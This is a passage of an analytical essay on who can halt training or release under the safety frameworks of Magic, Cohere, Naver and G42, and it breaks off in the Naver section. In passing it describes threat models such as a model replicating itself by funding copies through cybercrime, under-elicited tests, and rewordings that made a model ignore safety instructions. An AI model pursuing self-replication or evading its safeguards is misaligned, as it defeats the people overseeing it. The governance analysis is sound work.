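# Decision authority and outside review in the safety frameworks of Magic, Cohere, Naver and G42

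## What did the four companies promise, and what would make a promise a check?

A safety framework is a document in which an AI developer describes how it identifies, tests for and responds to severe risks from its models. Most of these risks could kill many people or do enormous economic damage, such as help with biological weapons or attacks on computer networks. METR, a non-profit that evaluates what AI models can do, introduced the idea in 2023, and Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, published the first framework that September. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) counts twelve developers that had published one by December 2025.

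Most of these documents work in roughly the same way. The company identifies capabilities that would concern it, tests its models for them at certain points, and promises particular safeguards once a model comes close to having them. These safeguards are tighter security around the model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model, which a thief could copy) or filters on its outputs. The company also promises to stop some of its work if the safeguards aren't ready, but the frameworks differ a good deal on what stops and who has the power to stop it.

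Magic, Cohere, Naver and G42 have all signed the voluntary Frontier AI Safety Commitments, or Seoul commitments, which the British and South Korean governments announced at the AI Seoul Summit on 21 May 2024. Signatories promised to publish a safety framework by the next summit, held in France in February 2025. The copy in AGORA, an archive of AI policy documents, has eight numbered paragraphs on how signatories should manage and explain the risks (*Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024*, 2024).

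Under Paragraph IV, signatories commit to writing down in advance what they will do if a model reaches the company's own thresholds for intolerable risk, and to continuing only if they assess that the remaining risk would stay below those thresholds. In the extreme, they "commit not to develop or deploy a model or system at all". That is a strong promise, but the company sets the thresholds, measures the model against them and judges whether the safeguards suffice. Governments and other "trusted actors" should have input on the thresholds, though nobody outside the company has to agree with the result.

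Paragraph VI requires less on internal organisation. A signatory has to assign "roles, responsibilities and sufficient resources", which it could do with a chart that no outsider sees. Paragraph VII does call for public transparency about how the company carries out its promises, but the company may withhold details that would increase risk or reveal too much commercial information.

Paragraph VIII requires the company to explain how, "if at all", governments, academics, civil society and the public take part in assessing its models' risks, the adequacy of its framework and its adherence to that framework. Read literally, the paragraph would allow a company to comply by explaining that no outsider takes part.

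The commitments apply only to "frontier AI", which the text defines as highly capable general-purpose models that match or exceed the most advanced ones. A developer some way behind the leaders could argue that the promise doesn't yet cover anything it builds. That reading is plausible for companies the size of these four, so the wording of their own frameworks matters more than the wording they signed.

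### The four companies

According to Sequoia Capital's *Founder Eric Steinberger on Magic’s Counterintuitive Approach to Pursuing AGI*, Eric Steinberger started Magic, a Californian company, in 2022 to automate the software engineering needed for artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that can do most of the intellectual work people do. *Magic*, a profile by the investor CapitalG, names Steinberger as chief executive and describes the company as a public benefit corporation, whose directors weigh a stated public purpose alongside shareholders' returns.

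Cohere, a Canadian company, sells language models to businesses and public bodies, which can run them on their own servers. When Cohere (2025) announced its framework, it said it was "not focused on speculative risks" but on practical problems its customers face today.

Naver is a South Korean internet company that offers consumer services such as search and shopping. The UN Global Compact, a responsible business initiative, lists it as publicly traded. Naver's in-house AI Safety Center manages its safety framework.

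G42 is a technology group in Abu Dhabi. In the passages METR quotes, the first dangerous capabilities it promises to monitor are help with biological threats and with offensive cyber operations.

Whether anyone could overrule the people in charge depends on votes, board seats and offices held, which differ among the companies. Magic might fit the description "small lab under its founder's control", but Naver and G42 clearly don't.

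| Company | Joined the Seoul commitments | First framework | METR finds conditions for halting training | METR finds conditions for halting release |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Magic | By 7 February 2025 | *AGI Readiness Policy*, by October 2024 | Yes | No |
| Cohere | 21 May 2024 | *Secure AI Frontier Model Framework*, 11 February 2025 | No | No |
| Naver | 21 May 2024 | *AI Safety Framework*, 17 June 2024 | No | Yes |
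| G42 | 21 May 2024 | *Frontier AI Safety Framework*, by March 2025 | Yes | Yes |

Magic joined after the first sixteen signatories. The UK government (2024) added organisations to its official page on 7 February 2025, and the regulatory news service MLex (2025) identified them that day as Magic, the chip designer Nvidia and the Chinese developers MiniMax and 01.ai. Magic already had a policy by then, since the 2024 edition of METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* links to it. So Magic's document isn't a response to a promise made in Seoul, whereas Naver (2024) dated its first framework less than four weeks after the summit. Naver has since replaced that framework with its *AI Safety Framework 2.0* (2026), dated 7 July 2026. Cohere published its framework during the Paris summit, and the March 2025 edition of METR's *Common Elements* includes G42's.

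The four companies did more than some of their peers by publishing a framework at all. In December 2025, ten months after the deadline, METR's count of companies with published frameworks did not include eight of the twenty that had signed. Two of the eight had produced lesser documents. According to the index in METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, IBM had summarised its existing practices and Samsung had written a framework for AI that runs on devices. The commitments contain no penalty for missing the deadline.

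The last two columns of the table are based on METR's reading of the texts as of December 2025, before Naver's revision. A "yes" means that METR found such a condition in the text, whether or not anyone at the company would invoke it.

### Stopping training, stopping a release, and merely objecting

Halting release keeps a model away from customers, but the trained model still exists. Somebody could steal the weights, staff may keep using it, and the company can continue training a stronger successor. Halting training addresses these dangers earlier but requires the company to give up more. OpenAI's framework, as METR quotes it, has a separate level for each situation. At "High" capability the company must have safeguards before deployment, and at "Critical" it must have them during development, whether or not it plans to release the model.

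A framework can provide for halting a model's release but not its development, or the reverse. If it covers only release, the company may keep a dangerous model on its servers indefinitely, which is tolerable only if the servers are well guarded. If it covers only development, the company presumably wouldn't sell a model it had to stop developing, but the framework doesn't forbid the sale. And if the model has already finished training, there is no training run left to halt.

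The timing of a release decision also matters, because a company can fairly easily withhold a model before launch but may not be able to withdraw it as easily afterwards, particularly if customers run it on their own machines. Cohere (2025) says in its framework that it has no access to customers' data or computing environments in fully private deployments.

The other distinction is between advice and a veto. Someone with a veto can block a release. An adviser can only object, and whoever receives the objection may overrule it, often without having to tell anyone. Some arrangements fall in between. For instance, an adviser's objection may go automatically to the board of directors, or the chief executive may have to record the reasons for overruling it. The same distinction applies to external review, since an outside tester may examine a model thoroughly and still have no say in whether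 the company releases it.

### Five tests for a real check

Other industries have spent decades on the problem of managers who profit from taking risks. Campos, Papadatos and colleagues (2025), in *A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework*, draw on nuclear power, aviation and finance to propose how an AI developer should organise itself. Three roles carry most of the weight. A risk owner is a senior manager who is personally responsible for a particular risk. The board of directors, the body with legal authority over management, oversees the risk decisions that managers make. Audit is an independent function that checks whether the company's processes work, and its internal arm reports to a committee of the board, outside the business teams it examines. (G42's Frontier AI Governance Board is not a board of directors in this sense, since its announced members are executives.)

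They add a chief risk officer, who runs the process and challenges the risk owners but makes no risk decisions. This is meant to separate the person who warns about risks from the person who has a deadline to meet. In their account, the officer advises but has no veto, so the decision stays with senior managers, who typically gain from a launch. Any restraint therefore has to come from a rule fixed beforehand, from the board, or from auditors who will find out later. This makes the arrangement depend heavily on a board that can overrule the chief executive.

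Campos and colleagues base their proposal on established practice elsewhere. They don't measure whether AI developers with these roles make safer decisions, so the proposal is better evidence of what a serious arrangement includes than of how well it works.

The five tests below take these roles, together with the Seoul commitments, as their starting point. They are this reference's own, and no company or standards body has adopted them. A provision in a safety framework is a real check to the extent that there is:

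1. a named decider, meaning an identified person, office or body with the power to halt training or release;
2. a trigger that obliges the decider to act;
3. independence from those who gain by release;
4. information that reaches the decider unfiltered;
5. a way for outsiders to learn whether the company followed the rule.

Naming who decides is the easiest of these conditions to meet, since a job title is enough. A framework in which "the company" or "we" will decide doesn't meet it, because then no individual can be at fault for not deciding. Authority over release doesn't imply authority over training, so a framework may meet the condition for one and not the other.

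Campos and colleagues describe a strict version of the trigger. The company first sets a risk tolerance, the total risk it will accept. It then sets two measurable thresholds, one for capability and one for safeguards. If a model reaches the capability threshold, its safeguards must reach theirs. Any two of these three quantities determine the third. In their invented example, a model that scores 60% on Cybench, a set of cybersecurity tasks, must have a particular grade of security to keep economic damage within a limit expressed as $500 million and 1% a year. If the company can't reach the required safeguards, it must stop development until it can. The weakest triggers use phrases such as "may pause" or "will consider", which don't restrict the decision-maker at all.

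One reasonable objection to strict triggers is that the tests behind them are immature. Campos and colleagues concede that tying capability scores to amounts of risk remains difficult. Cohere goes further in its framework, criticising existing research on biological risk for looking at access to information while neglecting the rest of the chain that leads to harm, and for failing to compare language models systematically with tools such as the internet. If that is right, an automatic rule will sometimes stop a harmless model. This seems a good reason to let someone repeat a test before a halt becomes permanent, but a poor reason to have no trigger, since a false alarm causes a delay, while failing to stop a dangerous model may be impossible to undo.

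Independence comes in degrees, since employees often hold shares and directors often represent investors. It depends partly on who sets the decider's pay, who can dismiss the decider, and whether a delayed launch counts as that person's failure. The test is also met if the decider isn't independent but someone who doesn't stand to gain can overrule a decision to proceed. Independence matters more when the trigger is vague, because the decision then depends almost entirely on the character and position of whoever makes it, whereas a precise trigger leaves little to discretion.

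Even an independent decider can act only on the information they receive. Campos and colleagues observe that people at each level of management have incentives to perform well and report good news, so senior managers may receive only a small fraction of the relevant information. The worst channel would be a summary written by the person responsible for the launch date. A framework can counter this problem with an escalation route that bypasses the product team, anonymous reporting, or an internal audit function that may investigate any process.

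Finally, outsiders can read a company's rules in its published framework, but they need other evidence to know whether the company followed them. That evidence could come from an auditor's report, test results published with the decision they led to, or incident reports to a regulator. The Seoul commitments allow companies to withhold results that would be dangerous to publish, but under the same paragraph they should still share the more detailed material with trusted actors, including their home governments. The outsiders who check therefore needn't be the general public.

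### A case to try them on

Suppose that two weeks before launch, an internal test shows that a model gives a novice substantial help towards a biological weapon. The exact form of that help doesn't matter here.

Some of the frameworks already describe something close to this finding. In the passages that METR quotes, Magic describes a model that could enable a non-expert to make a viable pandemic agent, and G42 describes one that enables somebody with only introductory biology experience to develop a biological weapon. The finding is also plausible. METR cites OpenAI's judgement that versions of its deep research system, before safeguards, were "on the cusp" of meaningfully helping novices create known biological threats.

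Two weeks is short enough that a delay would hurt people inside the company at once, since customers may be expecting the model and staff will have worked towards the date. The people who would benefit are strangers who will never hear of it. Because the test is internal, nobody outside knows the result. The model hasn't reached customers, so withholding it would still work, but halting its training would matter only if the company meant to train it further.

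Someone on the evaluation team, a few levels below anyone who can change the launch date, will probably see the result first. The important questions about each framework are whom that person must tell, who can then delay the launch, whether the framework requires a delay, and whether anyone outside the company would find out if the model launched on schedule anyway.

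## Who can stop training or release at Magic?

Magic promises to halt development under one fairly precise condition, but the passages that METR and others quote from its policy don't specify who would decide on or order the halt. The board of directors is told when the condition arises and must approve any change to the number it depends on.

The *AGI Readiness Policy* was public by August 2024, when METR summarised it in a footnote as a promise not to deploy frontier coding models before testing them for dangerous capabilities and putting safeguards in place. Under the policy, if a model scores high enough on an ordinary coding test, Magic must have a full set of tests for dangerous capabilities. If those tests then produce an alarming result, Magic must add safeguards or, in the worst case, pause development.

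### The coding score

Magic's engineering team runs the coding tests, possibly with help from outside advisers. The main test is LiveCodeBench, a public benchmark of problems from programming contests, and Magic also uses private benchmarks. If a model scores above 50% on LiveCodeBench at the end of a training run, Magic must add a full system of dangerous-capability tests and planned safeguards to its policy. It must do this before "substantial further model development" or a public release of such models.

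A threshold like this makes sense for a small company, because tests for biological or cyber capabilities need specialists and there is little point in running them on a model that can barely program. METR places Magic among companies that "have not yet trained and deployed frontier models" and that commit to intensive testing only once their models approach frontier performance. A score is also much harder to dispute than a phrase such as "significant risk".

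But the score measures programming, and Magic's policy covers four dangers that don't all depend on it. Three of them do:

- Cyberoffense, where one warning sign is a model that cuts a malicious expert's cost of finding unknown software flaws, or of breaking critical infrastructure, at least tenfold.
- AI research, where the model speeds up AI progress dramatically or can effectively replace senior machine learning researchers.
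- Autonomous replication, where a model with access to its own weights could live off cybercrime and pay for copies of itself.

The fourth danger is help with biological weapons, which Magic lists only as "potentially" a concern. A model could be good at biology but mediocre at contest problems, and its coding score then wouldn't reveal the danger. This gap is smaller for a company that trains models mainly to write code, though such models usually also learn from a lot of general text. Magic also promises to test any model that exceeds the current frontier of coding performance before deploying it publicly, but that doesn't close the gap because it too depends on coding ability.

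The score also depends on how much effort the engineers put into the test. METR points out that better prompts, extra tools and more computing time can all raise a model's score. It doesn't list Magic among the seven companies whose policies provide for drawing out a model's full abilities. A half-hearted test could therefore leave a model at 48% without anyone falsifying results, and the engineering team, which presumably built the model, would have no obvious reason to try harder.

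### Who orders the halt?

Magic's firmest commitment applies if a model passes the coding threshold before the dangerous-capability tests exist: "we will halt further model development until our dangerous capability evaluations are ready". This is a better trigger than most that a company could have written, because Magic wrote "will" rather than "may" and set a numerical threshold in advance.

The word "we" is a weakness in Magic's commitment because it doesn't identify who makes the decisions that a halt requires. Even if a score triggers the halt automatically, someone has to judge whether the tests are adequate (Magic's own word), since the halt would end once the company called even a thin set of tests ready. Someone also has to decide which work counts as further development, and whether the halt applies to one model or to everything the company is training. A team with a deadline and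 a worried evaluator would disagree on these questions, and Magic doesn't name anyone to settle them.

The halt also comes fairly late. The threshold applies to a score at the end of a training run, so the rule wouldn't interrupt a run in progress. By the time it takes effect, the company already has the model and must give up the next round of training.

Magic promises less at the second stage. If the risk from any of the four dangers passes a "red-line", it will adopt safety measures that include "delaying or pausing development in the worst case" until it has mitigated or contained the capability. Again, it does not say who decides what counts as the worst case. A manager who wanted to keep training could say that filtering the model's outputs was enough, and it would be hard to show that this broke the policy.

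Magic's red lines are loosely defined in places, and the company calls its capability levels "illustrative". Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, scored twelve companies' frameworks against 65 criteria taken from risk management in other industries. They found measurable scenarios in Magic's cyberoffense level, such as one in which a talented computer science undergraduate with three months and $1 million of computing power has a substantial chance of breaking critical infrastructure. But they gave Magic only 25% for defining how much risk it will accept, because such scenarios describe what a model can do and not how much expected harm the company would tolerate. They gave it 0% for discovering dangers outside the four, because they found no procedure for doing so. A model that was dangerous in some other way might not trigger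 either stage.

At the AI research level, the finding that should lead Magic to consider a pause would probably look like success to many people inside the company. CapitalG describes Magic's purpose as building and safely deploying "aligned, superhuman AGI", and a model that can replace senior machine learning researchers would be very close to that. An independent decider would therefore be especially important at this level.

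Magic's policy in effect sets a condition on wide release, although METR doesn't include Magic among the companies with conditions for halting deployment, and the policy has no sentence of the form "we will not release". In a passage on safeguards that METR also quotes, Magic requires deployment mitigations for "wide use" if its tests for the four dangers give a positive result. If Magic can't produce these safeguards, it can't offer the model widely without breaking its policy. A limited release to selected customers might not count as wide use. Use by Magic's own staff wouldn't count either, and the policy says only that automated detection "may" apply to them.

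Magic notes that safeguards such as refusal training generally work only while the model is securely in its possession. But it commits to strengthening its security against theft "if and when" it sees evidence that its models are proficient in one of the dangerous areas. Magic would therefore have a dangerous model before it had the stronger security, unless it had already done that work for other reasons.

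### What the board hears and what it decides

If the engineering team sees evidence that a model has exceeded the coding thresholds, it must tell both the leadership team and the board of directors "immediately". This is probably the best feature of Magic's arrangement. Because the engineers report to the directors directly, a chief executive can't hold the news back until the next meeting unless the engineers break the policy.

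An appointed member of staff also reports to the board every quarter. In the passage METR quotes, the report covers Magic's progress in implementing the policy and its systems' current performance on the public and private coding benchmarks. Neither is a result from a dangerous-capability test, so a director who read only these reports might not know whether a model could help someone make a weapon.

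The staff member has a duty to report, but Magic doesn't give this person the power to delay a training run, or even an explicit right to recommend a delay. Stelling and colleagues found a risk officer of the kind that Campos and colleagues propose, or a role close to it, at only four of the twelve companies, and Magic wasn't one of them.

The passages give the board one decision, which is whether to let Magic raise the coding threshold or change the benchmarks. Magic writes that "such a change will require approval by our Board of Directors", with input from outside advisers on security and AI safety. Magic allows such changes because public evidence may show that more proficient models can spread freely without significant catastrophic risk. That's a fair reason, because a threshold set in 2024 could otherwise end up restricting models weaker than ones anybody can download.

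However, the quoted wording doesn't prevent the board from raising the threshold after a model has passed it, when the halt has begun to cost money. The directors would need to find some evidence and hear the advisers, but they wouldn't need the advisers' agreement. The approval rule comes directly after the passage about thresholds and benchmarks, so it isn't clear that the board must approve other changes, such as changes to the four dangers or to the promise to halt.

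Magic's board could use its legal authority over management to order training to stop after receiving the engineers' notice. The policy makes such an order more likely by keeping the board informed, but it doesn't require the board to meet, vote or give reasons. Whether the board would go against the founders depends on who sits on it and who can remove its members. Steinberger and his co-founder Sebastian De Ro are presumably both in the leadership team that receives the notice, since Steinberger is chief executive and De Ro, according to CapitalG, is chief technology officer.

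### A dangerous result two weeks before launch

In the hypothetical biological-weapons case, the first person at Magic to see the result would probably belong to the internal team that develops and runs the dangerous-capability tests. According to the policy as Stelling and colleagues quote it, this team "may include technical experts, security researchers, and relevant subject matter experts".

The evaluator's first problem is that the duty to give the board immediate notice applies to the coding thresholds. If the model passed 50% on LiveCodeBench some months ago, the engineers have already sent that notice, and the quoted passages don't require a second one for the biological result. The quarterly report might not help either, because it covers coding scores and progress on the policy, and it might be due after the launch. A conscientious evaluator would surely tell a manager and might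 well write to the board, but would be relying on good sense and some courage, without a written procedure to follow.

The next argument would be about whether the model has crossed Magic's red line for biology, which is that a non-expert using it "can synthesize a viable pandemic agent", or that an expert using it can make a novel threat. A model could give substantial help towards a weapon without reaching that level. Someone who wanted to keep the launch date could say that the novice in the test still failed at several steps, or that the agent couldn't cause a pandemic. Someone who wanted to delay could answer that the levels are only illustrative and that the team ran the test to get an early warning. Both positions are defensible, and Magic doesn't name anyone to decide between them.

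If the result does count, Magic couldn't make the model widely available without mitigations, so it would have to train the model to refuse such requests, filter its outputs, or wait. Two weeks might be enough to train refusals, but it's less likely to be enough to find out whether a determined user can get around them. In these passages, the only standard Magic sets for the refusals is that the model be trained to refuse "robustly". Magic would most probably launch on time or slightly late, with safeguards that it considered good enough. That launch might be safe, but a customer couldn't tell it apart from one in which management had overruled the evaluator, because both notices go to people inside the company.

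If the model had instead scored 45% on LiveCodeBench, Magic's framework would not yet require a full system of dangerous-capability tests. The company could launch the model without having run the biological test, unless the model exceeded the frontier of coding performance, which is unlikely at that score.

### The record since 2024

Magic left much of the policy for later, including the dangerous-capability tests. It gave refusal training and output monitoring as examples of deployment mitigations, said that other kinds would likely be necessary, and promised to publish the full set "by the time we complete our policy implementation".

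More than a year later, METR's December 2025 edition still quoted the promise in the future tense, next to the same two examples. The assessment by Stelling and colleagues, from the same month, quotes a text in which Magic refers to its "initial commitments" and says it may add more threat models. This is decent evidence that Magic hadn't published the full list by then, though not proof, since METR says only that its edition covers some companies' updated policies. Both works predate 2026, so they can't show whether Magic has since revised the policy, published the missing parts or released a model that the policy would cover.

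The lack of change by late 2025 may have an innocent explanation. Magic owes the full system of tests and safeguards only after a model passes 50% on LiveCodeBench, and perhaps none had. METR's description of Magic as a company that hadn't yet trained and deployed a frontier model fits this explanation, although scoring 50% on LiveCodeBench isn't the same as reaching the frontier. Alternatively, a model may have passed, and Magic either raised the threshold or carried on without completing the policy. Magic's engineers and directors would know which happened, but outsiders would need the benchmark scores, which Magic promises only to its board.

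## Who decides that a Cohere model is ready for customers?

Under Cohere's framework, the chief executive delegates to the Chief Scientist the "final authority" to determine whether products are safe, secure and ready for customers. Magic's policy has no equivalent. Cohere's clause has some value because, if a model did harm after launch, everyone inside the company would know who had decided to launch it.

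The authority covers only release. The framework has no rule for stopping a training run. If tests go badly during training, Cohere says it adjusts the data and the algorithms.

### What the chief executive delegates

A chief executive who delegates a decision can ordinarily take it back, and Cohere's framework sets no condition for revoking the delegation to its Chief Scientist. If the Chief Scientist refused to approve a launch, Aidan Gomez, Cohere's chief executive and co-founder, could apparently reclaim the decision or appoint a more willing Chief Scientist without breaking the policy. He might well never do this, because overruling a chief scientist on safety would look bad, and the scientist could resign and explain why. But that restraint comes from concern for reputation rather than from anything Cohere has written down.

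The framework requires no second signature to approve a launch and gives the board of directors no role in the decision. An evaluator who thinks the Chief Scientist has made a mistake has nobody to appeal to. Cohere also has no equivalent of Magic's rule that engineers must notify the board, so its directors may not know when to step in.

It's also slightly unclear which releases the clause covers, since it refers to "products" and "customers". Cohere sometimes publishes a model's weights for anyone to download, and most people who download them aren't customers in the ordinary sense. Presumably the Chief Scientist still has to approve the model if Cohere also sells it, but a release purely for researchers might fall outside the clause.

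### Who holds the authority now?

Phil Blunsom was presumably Chief Scientist when Cohere published the framework in February 2025. That August, Cohere promoted him from chief scientist to chief technology officer and appointed Joelle Pineau, who had led Meta's Fundamental AI Research lab, as its first chief AI officer, according to *Cohere president Martin Kon stepping down, remains “key member” of the team* in BetaKit, a Canadian technology news site. The article didn't name a new chief scientist. Neither did BetaKit's *Marzieh Fadaee promoted to head of Cohere Labs* a month later, which called Blunsom the "former chief scientist". Pineau was still chief AI officer in May 2026, according to The Star's *Canada's Cohere embraces 'low drama' amid AI giant tumult*.

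The final say over releases may therefore belong to a post that nobody holds. Outsiders can't tell whether Pineau took over the authority, Blunsom kept it in his new job, it went back to Gomez, or Cohere has a chief scientist whom it hasn't announced.

Pineau would be the natural choice to approve releases, but BetaKit reported that her job is to direct research and product development. If she also approves releases, she judges whether models are ready while leading the work of building them, and a delay would count against her own results. A chief technology officer would probably have a similar conflict. Even under the original arrangement, the chief scientist is unlikely to have been a detached judge, because the company depends on its models.

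Cohere promised updates when it announced the framework, but no version after 1.0 appears to be public. In December 2025 the company published a post on governance, Cohere's *Building trust in AI* (2025). Its summary refers to "frameworks, practices, and policies" that guide the development and use of models, but mentions neither the Chief Scientist nor release decisions. Cohere's legal page lists this governance approach and the framework separately, so the approach hasn't replaced the framework, and the delegation to the Chief Scientist is still the published rule.

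### "No significant regressions"

Cohere's Chief Scientist decides whether a model is ready for customers, based on a final evaluation of performance and safety. The modelling function (the part of the company that builds the models) runs this evaluation as launch approaches. Cohere considers a model safe to launch when its tests show "no significant regressions compared to our previously launched model versions", meaning no results significantly worse than those of the earlier versions. It calls this standard its "bright line".

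Software companies have long tested for regressions. A model given extra training in programming may start to obey abusive requests that it used to refuse, and comparing it with the previous version will catch this with little effort. Cohere also adds to its tests over time. When its testers looked for rewordings of a safety instruction that made a model ignore it, the company turned their data into a new evaluation and ran it on later versions.

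The word "significant" is a difficulty because Cohere doesn't define it. Suppose a company tests each version of a model with 1,000 harmful requests and counts the refusals. The figures below are invented.

| Version | Harmful requests refused | Change from previous version | Change from version 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 95.0% | – | – |
| 2 | 93.5% | −1.5 points | −1.5 points |
| 3 | 92.0% | −1.5 points | −3.0 points |
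| 4 | 90.5% | −1.5 points | −4.5 points |
| 5 | 89.0% | −1.5 points | −6.0 points |
| 6 | 87.5% | −1.5 points | −7.5 points |

If "significant" has its statistical meaning, each of these versions passes when the company compares it with the one before. With 1,000 requests per version, the standard error of the difference between two neighbouring versions is between 1.0 and 1.5 points, so a drop of 1.5 points is well short of the two standard errors that statisticians usually want before they rule out chance. Yet the number of requests the model fails to refuse rises from 50 in version 1 to 125 in version 6. The rule is also easier to satisfy when a company tests with fewer requests. With 10,000 requests, the standard error for the first comparison would have been about a third of a point, and version 2 would have failed.

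Cohere's wording permits a stricter reading. Because "versions" is plural, the rule might require comparing a new model with every earlier one, in which case version 3 fails against version 1. Elsewhere in the framework, Cohere promises to investigate and mitigate "any" performance regressions before deployment, and under that wording even version 2 needs repair. Someone has to choose between these readings shortly before a launch, and the modelling staff and the Chief Scientist are the obvious candidates.

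A comparison with earlier models also can't reveal a danger that no test measures. Suppose the old model could find an exploitable flaw in 2% of unfamiliar programs and the new one can in 30% (these numbers are invented too). If Cohere doesn't test for this, the final evaluation won't show the change. If it does but treats the test as a measure of programming skill, the higher score will look like an improvement.

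Cohere's latest large model is much better than its predecessor at a related skill, agentic coding, in which a model carries out programming tasks by itself. *Introducing Command A+* (2026) reports that Command A+ scored 25% on Terminal-Bench Hard, a test of this skill, while its predecessor, Command A Reasoning, scored 3%. The gain doesn't make Command A+ a hacking tool, but under the regression rule it counts simply as an improvement. Cohere also has a growing commercial interest in such skills. In 2026 it bought Aisle, which, according to BetaKit's *Cohere buys AI code review startup Cubic as acquisition spree continues*, has built autonomous systems for finding and fixing software vulnerabilities. Cohere wants these systems for cyber defence, but attackers also need to find vulnerabilities.

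The rule sets no minimum standard either, so if the previous version was unsafe in some respect, an equally unsafe successor passes. A new kind of model may also not have a proper predecessor to compare it with. Command A+, for instance, was Cohere's first reasoning model that could also interpret images.

The modelling staff have good reasons to trade a little safety for something else. One of Cohere's stated goals is to minimise "over-refusal", the refusal of harmless requests, and this can conflict with refusing harmful ones. The technical report *Command A* (2025) describes how Cohere trained six specialist versions of the model, one of them for safety, and merged them, which let the staff rebalance the result without further training. This makes it easy to repair a poor safety score before launch, but also to give up part of a good one. The people making these adjustments belong to the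 function that runs the final evaluation, so the Chief Scientist depends on them for both the model and the evidence about it.

### Why Cohere sets no thresholds for catastrophic risk

Cohere declines to set the capability thresholds that most frameworks rely on, because it considers the research on catastrophic risks too immature. It says that this research often doesn't clearly explain how the harm would happen, and that studies of biological risk don't systematically compare language models with the internet. It bases its release decisions on risks that are "known, measurable, or observable today". The examples it assesses in detail are discriminatory summaries of job applications, insecure code, child sexual abuse material, and malware.

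This is partly right. Given Cohere's customers, a biased summary that leads to somebody losing a job is a likely harm, and a framework that dealt only with pandemics would miss it. A threshold nobody can measure is also a poor trigger.

It is nearly impossible to measure how likely a model is to cause a catastrophe, but a company can test what the model can do. It could give two groups of novices the same harmless stand-in for a dangerous task, one with the model and the internet and the other with only the internet. If the group with the model did much better, that would be important evidence that the model could help novices with the dangerous task, even if the company still couldn't put a probability on an attack. Cohere complains that the research lacks this comparison, which is a good argument for running the experiment, and Cohere could set a threshold for the result.

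Waiting for observed harm works reasonably well for frequent harms that a company can correct, such as biased summaries, but it works badly for rare disasters, because the company would have no harm to observe until a disaster happened.

Cohere's risk ratings also depend on the setting in which customers use its models. The company rates the severity of malware as high to very high but its likelihood as low "in enterprise contexts", since employers usually control what their staff may do with company systems. That's plausible for a bank, but Cohere acknowledges that the same model in a consumer chatbot would have a different risk profile. The low rating also doesn't apply to Command A+, which anyone can download, including people with no employer watching them. The framework has no separate assessment for open releases.

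Cohere would have a better defence if it could show that equally capable open models were already available, so that its own release added little danger. This may be true of much of what it has released so far. To show this, Cohere would have to compare its models with other companies' models on dangerous tasks, but its release rule compares them with its own earlier versions. The defence would also weaken as Cohere caught up with the leading companies, and it is raising up to 7 billion Canadian dollars, partly to pay for the computing infrastructure to train "frontier-level enterprise models" (Cohere, 2026).

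### Safety results and open weights

In its framework, Cohere gives the example of evaluating new versions with standard tests such as BOLD, which checks for bias in the text a model writes, and publishing the results. The summary table in the technical report *Command A* compares the 2025 model with its rivals on academic, agentic, coding and multilingual tests, but not on safety. The only other Cohere model in the table is the much smaller Command R7B. To check whether Cohere had followed its release rule, a customer would need safety scores for Command A and earlier versions on the same tests.

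The main documents for Command A+ have the same gap. Cohere's launch post of 20 May 2026 reports results for coding, reasoning, translation and speed, but none for safety. The model card, Cohere Labs' *command-a-plus-05-2026-w4a4*, has none either. The technical documentation mentions that Cohere filters harmful material out of the training data, and it lists Safety Modes, which are settings that let a customer make the model more or less strict, but it gives no scores for either measure. A developer can learn from these three pages that Command A+ produces output up to 63% faster than Command A Reasoning, but not whether it refuses more or fewer harmful requests. Cohere may have tested the model carefully and kept the results private, or published them somewhere else.

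This matters more for Command A+ than for a model that Cohere keeps on its own servers, where the company can watch for misuse and cut off an account. In a private deployment, Cohere has to rely on the customer to monitor for misuse. With open weights, nobody has to monitor anything, and a skilled user can retrain the model to stop refusing.

Cohere has also loosened its licence terms. It released Command A's weights for non-commercial use, with an addendum on acceptable use. Command A+ has an Apache 2.0 licence, which lets anyone modify the model, sell it and use it for any purpose, and which cannot be revoked. Cohere Labs' page recorded 86,408 downloads in one month of the most compressed version, which can run on two Nvidia H100 chips. Some of those will be repeats by the same people or automated systems. If Cohere discovered a serious danger, it could take the page down but couldn't recall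 the copies people had already downloaded.

### The biological result at Cohere

Cohere's framework doesn't require a test for biological weapons, so the company would be unlikely to have the hypothetical biological-weapons result two weeks before launch. The framework does provide for consulting domain experts and for staff who try to provoke harmful outputs, and one of them might find the problem.

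The evaluator would probably tell a manager in the modelling function, who would be preparing the final evaluation. The framework doesn't require anyone to pass the finding on to the Chief Scientist, though someone probably would. An evaluator who felt ignored could try the confidential channel for "security and other identified concerns" listed in Cohere's *Trust Center*, a page about the company's security controls. Cohere doesn't explain there who reads these reports or whether a report could delay a launch.

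The evaluator would do best to run the same test on the previous model, which should be possible within two weeks. If the old model gave little help and the new one gives a lot, the evaluator could argue that safety has regressed significantly and that the new model fails Cohere's own rule. A colleague who wanted to keep the launch date could reply that the new model is simply better at biology and that business customers are unlikely to misuse it, which is how Cohere already reasons about malware. If the old model was nearly as helpful, the new one would pass under the rule, even though the test had shown that Cohere was already selling a dangerous model.

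The Chief Scientist, or whoever now has that authority, would then decide alone. A cautious one could postpone the launch, and the words "final authority" would support that decision unless Gomez overruled it. A less cautious one could approve the model with an extra filter on its outputs. This might be defensible for a model on Cohere's own servers, where the company could later tighten the filter or withdraw the model, but not for an open release, because anyone who runs the weights on their own machine can leave the filter out. The framework has the same release rule for both, so the Chief Scientist would have to think of withholding the weights without being told to.

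## Who has the final say at Naver, and what changed in 2026?

Naver's 2024 framework and version 2.0, which it published on 7 July 2026, both give the final decision on AI safety to the board of directors or the board's risk management committee. This is formally stronger than Cohere's arrangement, because a board has legal authority over the chief executive and a Chief Scientist doesn't. Whether Naver's directors would use that authority depends partly on the company's shareholders and its founder, Lee Hae-jin.

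The most important change in 2026 is that version 2.0 of Naver's safety framework dropped the 2024 rule on releases. That rule kept some AI systems from users until safeguards worked and prohibited releasing others at all. The board still has the final say, but the framework no longer specifies when it should refuse a release.

### The route to the board in 2024

Naver's *AI Safety Framework (ASF)* (2024) lists three bodies. The Future AI Center brings different teams together to discuss potential risks "at the field level", which presumably means among the people doing the work. A risk management working group then determines which of these issues to raise to the board, and the board or its risk management committee makes the decision.

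The working group has no stated power to approve a launch, but it can keep a concern off the board's agenda. If the group thinks a concern isn't serious enough for the board, the directors may never learn about it, and the launch can go ahead without their agreement.

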